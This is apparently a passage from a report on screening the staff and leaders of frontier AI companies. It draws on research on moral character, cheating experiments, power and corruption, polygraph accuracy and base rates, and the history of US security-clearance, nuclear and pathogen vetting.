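Doris accepts that people have "local" traits, which are stable in one kind of situation but may disappear in a slightly different one. If he is right, a scientist's scrupulous lab notebooks are poor evidence of how honest she would be with a board. The assessor should look at what she did when she had bad news for someone with authority over her.

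The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes that the dime study had replication problems, although many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. It also describes an analysis of 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression, in which at least one bystander intervened 91% of the time. Many philosophers have replied to Doris and Harman that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Rarity is less of a problem for an AI company, which needs only a few trustworthy leaders, but the company still has to recognise them.

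Psychologists replied that one act is a poor measure of a person, just as one exam question is a poor measure of what a student knows, and that averaging many acts removes much of the noise. The table shows how well earlier conduct would predict later conduct if any two acts correlated at .23, as in the schoolchildren's tests.

| Earlier acts observed | Correlation with one later act | Correlation with the average of nine later acts |
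|---|---|---|
| One | .23 | .41 |
| Nine | .41 | .73 |
| Unlimited | .48 | .85 |

This evidence gives both sides some support. Averaging reveals a fairly stable tendency, but even unlimited observation predicts a single act with a correlation of only .48. Doris points out that Seymour Epstein, a leading advocate of averaging, called the prediction of particular behaviours in particular situations "usually hopeless". The value of a long record of conduct for vetting therefore depends on the harm. Such a record should help predict whether an executive will mislead a board for years, because that involves many dishonest acts. It is less useful for predicting whether an engineer will copy the model weights, which takes only one.

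*Moral Character in the Workplace* (Cohen, Panter and colleagues, 2014) offers the best evidence that a broad measure of character can predict conduct over several months. The researchers surveyed 1,514 employed Americans about some twenty traits, including self-control, Honesty-Humility and how guilty they would feel about acts such as keeping extra change from a shop. They sorted participants into groups with low, average and high moral character, then asked them weekly for twelve weeks about their helpful and harmful behaviour at work.

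People in the low group reported about 2.4 times as much harmful behaviour as the average group in the first of two studies and about four times as much in the second, after adjustment for age, income, type of employer and other differences. Coworkers also reported more harmful behaviour by the low group, although in the first study this difference was not quite statistically significant. They noticed no difference between the average and high groups. The survey therefore seems better for identifying people who are likely to behave harmfully than for identifying people who can be trusted with unusual power.

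Single traits were much weaker predictors, with correlations mostly between .1 and .3. The harmful behaviour included being rude to customers and leaving work early. Cohen and colleagues present their results as evidence against Doris's view, but he could reply that he expects people to be consistent across similar situations, such as twelve weeks in the same job. The surveys were also anonymous, and the researchers left open whether the questions would work on identifiable people who want to make a good impression, such as candidates for senior posts.

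### Cheating for small prizes

Economists have developed tasks that measure dishonesty without asking people to admit it. In a well-known version by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi (2013), each participant privately rolls a die and reports the result to the experimenter, who pays more for some numbers than for others. Participants can lie safely because the experimenter never learns what they rolled.

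The experimenter can still estimate how many people lied. Suppose that 100 people each roll once and 40 report the best-paid number. An honest group would report it about 17 times, so about 23 people probably lied. But the experimenter cannot tell the liars from the people who were lucky, so the task provides very little evidence about any one person's honesty.

Repeating the task helps detect cheating. If someone rolls a die 42 times and is paid by the total, an honest total will average 147 and fall between about 125 and 169 in 95% of cases. A person who reports every 1 as a 6 will average 182 and stand out, but one who does this only three times will average 162, well within the honest range. Anyone capable of building a frontier AI system could work out how much they could cheat without being detected.

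Most people cheat less than they could. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) pooled 90 experiments of this type with more than 44,000 participants, who on average gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

Several researchers have checked whether people who cheat in these tasks also break rules elsewhere. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) gave the 42-roll version to government nurses in India and found that those who reported higher totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. Zhixin Dai, Fabio Galeotti and Marie Claire Villeval (2018) found that public transport passengers in France who travelled without a ticket cheated more in the laboratory tasks. Alain Cohn and Michel Maréchal (2018) found that school pupils who cheated in a similar task were more disruptive in class, missed more homework and were absent more often.

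The results for nurses, passengers and pupils are consistent, which is encouraging because the misconduct was real and the researchers did not rely on a personality questionnaire. But the offences were common and fairly minor, and even when groups differ on average, many judgments about individuals can be wrong. The French study also suggests that scores depend on recent events. Fare dodgers who had just received a fine cheated less than other fare dodgers, so an executive who has recently had a scare might look more honest than usual.

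Other findings from cheating tasks have failed to replicate. Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Maréchal (2014) reported that bank employees cheated more at coin tossing after questions that reminded them of their profession. Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with bankers in other regions and found no significant effect. An earlier experiment had suggested that people cheat less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2018) found no such benefit when 19 laboratories repeated the experiment. These failures weaken the idea that a small reminder can easily make people more or less honest, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to measure a stable trait. They don't undermine the link between cheating tasks and real conduct.

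### What leaders do when they gain power

Even a stable trait might change when a person gains power. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) tested this by making Swiss business students the leaders of other students and letting them decide how much everyone earned. For every five points a leader gained by taking more money, the followers lost six.

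In the first experiment, the researchers randomly gave 162 leaders either one or three followers and either three or four ways to divide the money. The fourth option was the greediest. Of the leaders with one follower and three options, 39% took extra money at the group's expense. The figure was about 60% for those with only more followers or only more options, and 78% for those with both.

The second experiment is more relevant to vetting because the researchers measured the students' honesty several weeks beforehand, using the HEXACO questionnaire. Just before the game, they also asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% endorsed the greedy choice, and the researchers announced this to the whole group. The game had 15 rounds in three stages. All 168 leaders began with one follower. In the second stage, 72 of them received two more followers, and in the third they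 also received the extra option.

Nearly all the leaders said that a responsible leader would not make the greedy choice. Among those who said this, 47% of leaders with low power never made that choice in the later stages, compared with 19% of leaders with high power. Asking about principles was therefore a poor way to predict conduct, even for leaders whose power stayed the same.

Students who scored higher on honesty made fewer greedy choices at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty reduced the effect of power. They concluded that honesty "did not shield" leaders from corruption. However, if honest and dishonest leaders become greedier by the same amount, the honest ones are still less greedy at the end. With only 72 high-power leaders, the experiment could also have missed a moderate protective effect. The result gives reason to expect worse behaviour after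 a promotion, but it does not justify ignoring honesty when choosing whom to promote.

More conscientious leaders showed a larger increase in greedy choices, which is a problem for employers who use conscientiousness to screen for integrity. However, this was an average across the high- and low-power groups, and the researchers were reluctant to interpret it. Power had its largest effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018) suggested that power might corrupt such people by increasing their narcissism, especially their sense of entitlement. If so, a narcissism test before an appointment would underestimate how narcissistic they would be once in power. Screening candidates by the testosterone in their saliva would also be premature. Men in the study had over five times as much testosterone as women on average, so an employer would largely be selecting by sex.

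It isn't clear that power changed the students. The extra option tripled what a leader could gain from a greedy choice, so those leaders also faced more temptation. It also made two of the four options greedy instead of one of three, so random choices would have been greedy more often. Leaders with three followers could take the same amount while each follower lost only a third as much, which may have felt less harmful. In the second experiment, the estimated chance of a leader being greedy in all five rounds of a stage rose only from 20% to 25% with the extra followers, but to 39% once the more lucrative option was available.

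### Other experiments on power

Many psychologists have used a cheaper method, asking people to write about a time they had power. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) reported that this made people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated one of those experiments at 20 universities and found no such effect. Remembering power may be too weak a substitute for having it, which was one reason Bendahan and colleagues gave their leaders control over real money.

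Philip Zimbardo's 1971 prison experiment is the most famous experiment on power and among the least reliable. Students who played guards mistreated students who played prisoners, but critics say the researchers had encouraged the guards to be harsh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions calls to remove the experiment from psychology textbooks.

Findings on wealth and status also conflict. Paul Piff and colleagues (2012) reported that people of higher social class behaved less ethically. Cohen and colleagues found no relationship between income and misconduct in any of their three studies, although income is only one part of social class.

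Some evidence suggests that the effect of power depends on the person. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour among people who did not consider morality central to their identity, and with less among those who did. This is more hopeful for vetting than the Swiss result, but the two projects measured different traits and different kinds of power, so neither refutes the other.

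### Whether power corrupts, attracts or reveals

Lord Acton's remark that "power tends to corrupt" is a claim that power changes people. Dishonest leaders might also be common because people who want to exploit a position are the keenest to get one, or because power lets people act on tendencies they already had. These explanations are compatible, but they call for different precautions. If power attracts dishonest people, a company should be most careful about the candidates who want the job most. If power reveals existing tendencies, the company can learn a lot by giving people limited authority first. If power changes people, even an accurate assessment before appointment will go out of date, so the company has to keep checking.

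Random assignment rules out the possibility that the Swiss results reflect the kind of people who seek power, since none of the students had sought to lead. It does not show whether power changed the leaders or only gave them more opportunity to behave badly. Bendahan and colleagues propose an experiment that could. Researchers would give a leader more followers and more options, but keep the options for treating one original follower the same. If the leader began to treat that follower worse, greater temptation could not be the reason.

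The evidence on whether government jobs attract dishonest people differs between countries. Hanna and Wang found that Indian students who cheated at dice were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in Denmark, where dishonest students preferred better-paid work in the private sector. A likely explanation is that people who care most about money go where they expect to make the most of it, through bribes in India and salaries in Denmark. Jobs at the top of AI companies offer wealth, fame and influence, so they may attract dishonest people, but they also attract people worried about the technology. No experiment shows which group is more likely to reach the top.

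### From small stakes to a frontier AI company

The Swiss leaders in the second experiment earned $59 on average. They had no punishment to fear, because they were anonymous and the rules allowed the greedy choice. An executive would have to consider auditors, colleagues and prosecutors, which might keep a greedy person honest. But an executive might also be able to weaken those checks, which no leader in the game could do.

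Larger stakes could make people more honest or less honest. Someone who takes a few dollars from a stranger may still refuse to deceive a government because the harm would be much greater, and someone who is honest about small sums may be so only because they aren't worth lying for. A wealthy founder who knows that a board is watching would gladly give up $59 to look trustworthy, so his honesty in the experiment would be almost no evidence that he is trustworthy.

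Money may also be the wrong temptation to test. A chief executive might hide a failed safety test because he believes a more reckless competitor will win if his company slows down, or keep control of a powerful system because he trusts himself more than anyone else. Dice games give people no noble reason to lie, and the Swiss leaders had no cause to serve except their own earnings or their followers'. The leaders also had not spent years among subordinates who depended on them.

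Promotions within companies could provide more realistic evidence, because the managers' careers would be at stake and their work would be under real scrutiny. Researchers could compare how accurately managers report bad news to their superiors before and after they gain control of a large budget. Using colleagues who narrowly missed the same promotion as a comparison group would help separate the effect of power from the traits of people who seek it.

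## How many offenders screening catches when serious abuse is rare

The number of dangerous people a screen would stop depends on its validity, how rare such people are, and how many people the company is willing to turn away. If serious abuse is rare, a screen of ordinary validity misses most offenders, and nearly everyone it rejects is harmless. The same calculation is a strong argument against the polygraph, which US security agencies still use.

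### A thousand people and ten offenders

Suppose that 1,000 people have access to an AI company's most sensitive systems, and that ten of them would commit serious abuse. The company screens everyone and rejects the 100 people with the worst scores. With a validity of .30, which is within the range that studies of integrity tests report for misconduct, the result looks like this:

| | Harmless | Would commit serious abuse |
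|---|---|---|
| Passed (900) | 893 | 7 |
| Rejected (100) | 97 | 3 |

The screen does better than rejecting 100 people at random, which would catch one offender. But it turns away about 32 harmless people for each offender it catches, and it lowers the risk among those who pass only from 1% to about 0.8%. With a validity of .15, it would catch about two of the ten offenders.

These figures come from a method that Taylor and Russell published in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (1939) to show that modest correlations were more useful than critics thought. In their main example, half of a firm's current employees are satisfactory. If the firm uses a test with a validity of .50 to pick the best 30% of applicants, 74% of the new employees will be satisfactory. The AI company has much less room for improvement because offenders are rare, so its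 share of harmless people rises from 99% to 99.2%.

The calculation assumes that everyone has some tendency to commit abuse, that this tendency and the test scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the offenders are the 1% with the strongest tendency. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for such calculations, warns users to treat normality as an assumption rather than a fact. If the worst offenders stand out more than a bell curve implies, a screen will catch more of them than calculated. If debt or coercion drives offenders more than character does, a test of character will catch fewer.

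Combining methods improves screening. Suppose the company adds up the scores from a questionnaire, an interview and ratings by former colleagues, each with a validity of .30. If their errors are unrelated, the total has a validity of about .48, and rejecting the 100 people with the worst totals catches five of the ten offenders. If the scores themselves are uncorrelated, the validity is .52 and the screen catches five or six. But the methods probably overlap, since someone who charms an interviewer may have charmed former colleagues too. If the three scores correlate at .50 with one another, the validity is only .37 and the screen catches fewer than four.

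The company could instead require people to pass each test separately. If each of the three tests rejects its own lowest-scoring 10%, and their errors are unrelated, together they will catch nearly seven of the ten offenders, but about 260 people will fail at least one test. If the company relied on a single test with a validity of .30, it would have to reject even more people, about 500, to catch eight of the ten offenders.

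### The polygraph

A polygraph records physical responses such as heart rate while a person answers an examiner's questions, and the examiner uses the recordings to judge whether the person is lying. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US National Research Council, examined whether government agencies should use polygraphs to screen staff, particularly at the Department of Energy's laboratories.

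Most of the relevant studies fell below the standard that US science agencies usually require for funding. The committee used 57 of the better ones to estimate accuracy, but all of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes that researchers had told some participants to commit. Hardly any research covered screening, in which an examiner has no particular incident to ask about.

The National Research Council's review measures accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar will look more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The median was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in seven field studies, and the middle half of all the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. The screen with a validity of .30 in the worked example scores about 0.72 on this measure.

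The committee thought the polygraph figures were too high, even for specific incidents. Laboratory tests are run under unusually controlled conditions, and examiners in real cases often know something about the evidence before they begin. Screening is even harder because the questions are vague. Someone who once mentioned a secret project to a spouse may not know whether the honest answer to "Have you ever disclosed classified information?" is yes.

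One simulation of screening for spies and saboteurs reported an index of 0.90. But when truthful participants failed the test, examiners looked for an innocent explanation, and the researchers dropped some of these people from the study. They made no similar check on liars who had failed, so the test looked more accurate than it was. The only available study of real screening covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. Its results imply an index of 0.81, but it did not meet the committee's minimum quality standards.

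To show what even an optimistic accuracy would mean in practice, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and a polygraph with an index of 0.90:

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

Under the strict threshold, one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. Under the lenient one, one in 20 is, but eight of the ten spies keep their access. A more accurate test would reduce both kinds of error, but changing the threshold reduces one kind while increasing the other. If the index were 0.81 instead of 0.90, catching eight spies would mean failing about 3,400 loyal employees.

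The test screens poorly mostly because spies are rare. The National Research Council calculated that if the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty. A test can therefore be useful to detectives and still be a poor way to screen staff.

The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. Several agencies seemed to be using lenient thresholds. In one set of 8,784 counterintelligence tests at the Defense Department, only 3% of people showed significant responses or revealed something of substance. Such a programme may deter some spies or prompt others to confess, but it will miss most of the rest.

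In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) examined research published since 2003 on a common type of polygraph test. They found that the quality of research had changed little and that the main conclusions of the 2003 review still stood. They also found that supporters of the test, who claim it is at least 90% accurate, had misrepresented the review as backing them. A Defense One commentary (2025) cites a 2004 review by the American Psychological Association that was similarly sceptical.

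The Pentagon still uses polygraphs. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) writes that a 27-year career at the CIA left him wary of the certainty they can seem to offer. AI has not yet provided a proven alternative. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Critics said such tools lacked scientific backing. The agency that vets people for security clearances then said its current polygraph research involved no large language models and no analysis of voices or facial expressions. It did not comment on other AI models for spotting deceptive speech patterns.

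### Judging a handful of executives

An AI company may have only about ten top executives and directors. Even if all ten are harmless, the screen in the worked example will flag at least one of them about 64% of the time. The company then has to decide what to conclude about a person from one bad result.

Offenders in the example are about three times as likely as harmless people to fail the screen, so failing it roughly triples the odds that someone is an offender. The resulting probability depends on how likely that seemed beforehand. The table assumes the screen separates offenders from harmless people equally well at every level of risk.

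| Estimated risk before the screen | After failing | After passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 26% | 8% |
| 30% | 57% | 25% |

Nobody knows which row applies to the head of an AI company. Misleading a board may well be more common than spying, so the first row could be too optimistic. But even in the last row, a board that dismissed everyone who failed would be wrong more than 40% of the time.

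People often misread such results. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* describes a 1955 observation that psychologists tended to mix up the share of people with a condition who show a certain sign and the share of people with the sign who have the condition. A director who hears that a polygraph catches 80% of spies may make the same mistake and conclude that someone who failed it is 80% likely to be a spy. Under the strict threshold in the 2003 review, the probability is actually 0.5%.

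If an executive with a starting risk of 1% fails three screens whose errors are unrelated, the risk rises to about 24%. That would justify a serious investigation, but the executive is still about three times as likely to be harmless as not. To raise the risk from 1% to 50%, the company would need evidence about 100 times as likely to exist for an offender as for anyone else. No personality test provides evidence nearly that strong. An email showing that the executive knew a safeguard had failed, on the day he told the board that it worked, might be enough.

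Asking about a particular event also helps because there are fewer suspects. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) reported that some of the highest-ranking officers in the US military took polygraph tests in a leak investigation. Suppose twelve people had seen a leaked document and one of them had leaked it. In one of the 2003 review's examples, the test catches half of the liars and wrongly fails about 12% of truthful people. If one of the twelve failed that test, the chance that this person was the leaker would rise from 8% to about 28%. That is much more informative than a general screen, but it would still be a weak basis for ending a career.

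### When a weak screen is worth using

The case for screening anyway is that missing an offender may do far more harm than rejecting a harmless applicant. Turning away 32 harmless applicants to stop one person from stealing a dangerous model could be worthwhile if equally able applicants can take their places. The 2003 review makes a similar point about government jobs. A strict threshold makes more sense when an undetected offender could do great damage, and a false positive does less harm before hiring, because the applicant doesn't yet have specialised training or secret knowledge that would be lost.

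Taylor and Russell showed that a test of modest validity helps more when the employer can hire a smaller share of applicants. If the AI company hired only the 10% of applicants with the best scores, a test with a validity of .30 would reduce the risk from 1% to about 0.15%, and one with a validity of .15 would reduce it to about 0.45%. These estimates assume that the bell curve holds at both extremes. The company would need ten applicants for every post and would have little room left to choose the best engineers.

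This argument works better for junior staff than for leaders. According to the review, rejecting a nuclear physicist would probably do more harm than rejecting a baggage screener, because both the employer and the physicist would struggle to find a substitute. The same applies to a leading AI researcher, and even more to a founder who controls the company. A board can pass over one of five good candidates for chief executive on weak evidence, but it needs much better grounds to remove the current one.

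Even a company that can replace everyone it rejects will keep most of its offenders. If the AI company fills the 100 vacancies with people who passed the same screen, it will have about 7.7 offenders among its 1,000 staff instead of ten. If each offender has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, screening would lower the chance of at least one disaster from 65% to about 56%. That reduction is worthwhile if the disaster is terrible enough, but a disaster would still be more likely than not.

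False positives also do harm beyond the loss of staff. The 2003 review cites a commission that found several hundred unresolved polygraph cases at the CIA. The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, with "a devastating effect on morale". People with rare skills may avoid an employer that could put them under suspicion for no good reason. An AI company might lose its most scrupulous researchers this way if they also have the easiest time finding work elsewhere.

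A company can reject fewer harmless people by treating a bad result as a reason to look further, which is how the National Research Council thought agencies should use polygraph results if they used them at all. Suppose the company investigates the 100 people who failed, and the investigation identifies two thirds of the offenders among them and wrongly condemns 5% of the others. The company would then reject about two offenders and five harmless people, instead of three and 97. Such an investigation may be hard to carry out, though. The review found no second test for spies known to be more accurate than the polygraph, and when agencies did investigate, they usually cleared anyone who had not already confessed.

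False confidence in the people who pass may be the more serious danger. The committee found a widespread belief among security officials that someone who passed a polygraph was "cleared", although passing adds little to the assurance that the rarity of spies already gives. Agencies that share this belief may relax their other precautions, and some spies have passed their vetting. In the worked example, screening cuts the number of offenders by 23%. If managers then became careless enough to make each remaining offender 30% more likely to succeed, the company would expect as many successful abuses as with no screening.

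## The record of vetting for secrets, nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens

The US government has vetted millions of people for work with secrets, nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens. Its records show how many people it rejected, and court cases show some of the people it wrongly approved. But no published study seems to have measured how much espionage or sabotage the vetting prevented.

### Security clearances

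A security clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, reports that about 5.4 million people were eligible to see classified information or hold a sensitive post in October 2022. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency makes 85% of the government's clearance decisions, according to its *Mission Fact Sheet Personnel Vetting* (2025).

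An applicant first fills in a questionnaire about matters such as debts, drug use, foreign relatives and mental health. Investigators use the answers to check the applicant's background and write a report. An official called an adjudicator then judges the report against thirteen published guidelines, including ones on money, foreign influence and criminal conduct. A bad finding does not automatically disqualify the applicant. The adjudicator considers nine factors, including how serious and recent the conduct was and whether someone could use it for blackmail, but any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. Applicants who fail can contest the decision. Those who pass undergo continuous vetting, which means repeated or automatic checks for as long as they hold the position.

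Some people start work before the investigation ends. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Personnel Management set for all agencies, allow temporary access to secrets once the most informative record checks are complete.

It is hard to find out how many people fail vetting. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, which Jones wrote for a job board, collects the official figures. In fiscal 2021 the Defense Department closed 836,461 cases and denied or revoked eligibility in 1,810 of them, or 0.22%. That total includes reviews of existing staff and some checks unrelated to clearances, so the rate for new applicants could be quite different. In fiscal 2015 the CIA denied 8.5% of its new cases and the National Security Agency (NSA) 6.1%, while the FBI and the State Department each denied 0.1%. The last two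 often drop unsuitable people earlier and don't count them as denials. The NSA's rate was 9.2% in the previous year's report, according to C4ISRNET's *NSA, NGA lead in clearance rejection* (2015).

More recent figures are missing or doubtful. The government withheld the percentages from ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). GAO checked clearance data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found more than 60% of it unreliable. One agency reported 839 decisions on Top Secret clearances for contractors, but Jones notes that its case records showed only 142.

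Most denials seem to be about money. Financial problems were among the reasons in 378 of the 486 cases that defence contractors lost in 2017. Personal conduct, which includes lying, was a reason in 102 cases, drug use in 66 and foreign influence in 33. Psychological problems rarely matter on their own. In about 2.4 million decisions between 2012 and 2018, the Defense Department turned down or removed 12 people for psychological reasons alone.

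The 2017 cases are also some evidence that investigations work. The government had given 165 of the 486 contractors temporary clearances, and 151 of those 165 had hidden a problem that the early checks missed and the full investigation found. An applicant can lie on a questionnaire much more easily than he can falsify a court file or a credit record. But the investigators found debts and past misconduct, and no one knows whether any of these people would have betrayed a secret.

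### Americans who spied

The Defense Department has studied espionage by collecting cases of people who betrayed secrets. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses public sources to describe 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. The table shows what clearance they held when they began.

| Clearance | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
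|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Secret or Confidential | 13 | 19 | 11 |
| None | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Unknown | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Of the 209 known spies, 138 held a clearance, so about two thirds had passed the government's vetting. That share doesn't measure how often vetting fails, because people without access to secrets have little to sell, and most spies would therefore be cleared even if the process stopped nearly everyone who was dangerous. Even among the 62 who had no clearance, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, and ten relied on their memory of classified information.

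Money was a motive for 45% of those who began spying in the 1980s but only 28% of those who began after 1989, and 68% of the later group received no payment. Divided loyalties were the second most common motive, at 22%. A vetting process that rejects people mostly over debt therefore screens for a motive that most recent spies did not have.

The harder problem for vetting is that people often develop a motive only after the government has investigated them. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, an article drawing on 35 years of work at the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, concludes that all but one of more than 200 convicted spies appear to have joined the government without bad intentions. Their debts, grievances or new loyalties came later. The exception was Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top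 analyst on Cuba while working for Cuban intelligence.

"All but one" is probably too strong, though the few exceptions don't change the general pattern. Herbig describes how Cuban intelligence recruited Walter Kendall Myers and told him to look for a job that would give him access to secrets. It also recruited Marta Rita Velazquez years before she became a government lawyer. Velazquez brought in Montes, a fellow student, and the two went to Cuba for training that included practice polygraph tests. Velazquez moved to Sweden and has never stood trial.

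The article's conclusion that the first vetting of these people was correct doesn't quite follow, because someone with no plan to spy at 25 may still have the vanity or recklessness that leads to spying at 40. The studies of personality tests give little reason for optimism that an investigator could have spotted those traits.

A person with a clearance can start leaking secrets late in a career, as Benjamin Bishop did. He was a retired Army lieutenant colonel of 59, working as a defence contractor with a Top Secret clearance, when he met a Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011. They became lovers, and he gave her classified information, some of it about nuclear war plans. His clearance required him to report contacts with foreigners, and when he reported her, he changed her name to a man's.

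### Programmes for nuclear personnel

People who handle nuclear weapons need a security clearance and also belong to a personnel reliability programme, which aims to ensure that they are stable and fit for the work as well as loyal. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the US government's biosecurity advisory board, describes what such programmes usually include. Candidates may undergo a background investigation, a medical examination, a psychological evaluation, drug and alcohol tests, a credit check and a polygraph test before admission. Afterwards, supervisors watch for changes in behaviour, and staff have to report their own problems and those of colleagues. Many programmes repeat the medical and psychological reviews and test for drugs at random.

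Nuclear security also relies on two-person rules, which forbid anyone to do certain work without a second authorised person who can see and stop a mistake or a crime. These rules don't require anyone to judge character, but they fail if the two people conspire or if someone coerces both.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes the theft of £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004. Two managers had to open the vault together, and the thieves had taken both managers' families hostage. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which about 10% of the insider crimes involved a conspiracy. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, no respondent considered a group of insiders a highly credible threat.

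Neither NSABB nor Bunn and Sagan report how many people the nuclear programmes remove, or why. Even if they did, the removal rate would be hard to interpret, because suspending an officer who has started drinking heavily may or may not have prevented an accident or a theft.

Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 civilian nuclear reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980. Most of the suspects were insiders. Bunn and Sagan add that in every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, an insider either committed the crime or helped. These findings show that insiders are the main danger, but not whether screening reduced the number of thefts, because nobody has a comparable group of unscreened nuclear workers.

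Vetting that relies on colleagues to report warning signs can fail badly. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and could move around parts of them without an escort. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of the union members did. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He is not known to have harmed any of the plants.

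### Access to dangerous pathogens

Biologists came under similar scrutiny after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in 2001, infecting at least 22 people and killing five. By 2009, anyone who wanted unescorted access to a "select agent", a germ or toxin on the government's list of severe threats, had to pass a Security Risk Assessment. Applicants gave their fingerprints and answered questions about crimes, drugs, mental illness and military discharge. Officials then searched federal databases for criminal records, links to terrorism and immigration problems. The law barred fixed categories of people, including anyone convicted of a serious crime or committed to a mental institution by a court. Approval lasted five years, but the FBI was notified if an approved person was arrested, and it had begun to recheck names about every six months.

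Fewer than 1% of applicants were in a barred category. NSABB took this as a sign that laboratories were already screening out unsuitable people, or that the check deterred them from applying. A simpler explanation, which fits the low failure rate equally well, is that very few trained microbiologists have a serious criminal record or terrorist connections.

In 2008 the government announced that it had been about to charge a scientist at a federal laboratory. Officials then asked the board whether all such researchers should join a reliability programme like the nuclear one. The board listed the qualities it would want in a scientist, such as emotional stability, sound judgement and freedom from vulnerability to coercion, but found that some were "exceedingly difficult to measure in any objective way". It was also unclear whether people with these qualities were less likely to misuse a pathogen.

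The board debated psychological testing at length. It accepted that a set of tests can often detect major mental illness, and that airlines and some military units have good reasons to use them. But subtler problems are harder to find, and the board thought it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to identify someone with malevolent intent. Testing every scientist would also be expensive, and there was no persuasive evidence that it would stop anyone.

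The board also saw little value in credit checks, calling them "essentially meaningless" for this group. Graduate students and tenured professors normally have very different finances, and there is no objective rule for judging reliability from debt. This is a problem for the clearance system, in which debt is the leading reason for denial. Debt may be more informative about people who could sell secrets to a foreign buyer, but money has become a less common motive among spies, which suggests that debt is less informative than it used to be.

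The board advised against a compulsory national programme. It feared that talented young researchers would choose other fields, which could leave the country less able to fight an epidemic. It preferred stronger database checks, more careful calls to previous employers, and laboratory heads who know their staff well and encourage them to report concerns. Many of the experts it consulted thought engaged leadership was the best defence.

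The evidence for the board's advice on good leadership is not much better than the evidence for personality tests. The board rejected the tests because nobody had shown that they work, but it recommended good leadership largely because experienced people said it works. It is still fair to treat the two differently, because good leadership, unlike testing, doesn't risk driving people out of science. Researchers at the board's public meeting were also unenthusiastic about a two-person rule, according to Imperiale's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability*, although that rule doesn't depend on predicting anyone's behaviour.

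### Ames, Hanssen and Ivins

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that people in several major American espionage and terrorism cases had already passed screening. The best known is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who passed polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow. Bunn and Sagan conclude that no organisation should assume its staff are safe because they have passed a check, even if the check is demanding and repeated.

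Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst convicted of espionage in 2001, worked in the part of the FBI that hunted for spies, so he knew how it did so. He searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and he avoided job moves that would have required a polygraph test. His behaviour raised alarms several times. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's safeguards need the closest monitoring.

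Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax at an Army laboratory, took his own life in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him with the anthrax attacks, so no court ever tested the case against him. If he was responsible, he does not fit the usual picture of a traitor. Bunn and Sagan think his main motive was to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, that he also hoped to help his career, and that he may not have intended to kill anyone. A check for disloyalty or terrorist sympathies would have found nothing, because he apparently believed he was helping his country prepare.

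Supervisors sometimes see obvious warning signs and don't act, so their observation is useful only if they have some reason to report what they see. Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years before he shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. His written evaluations were all positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and his superiors knew he would soon move to another base.

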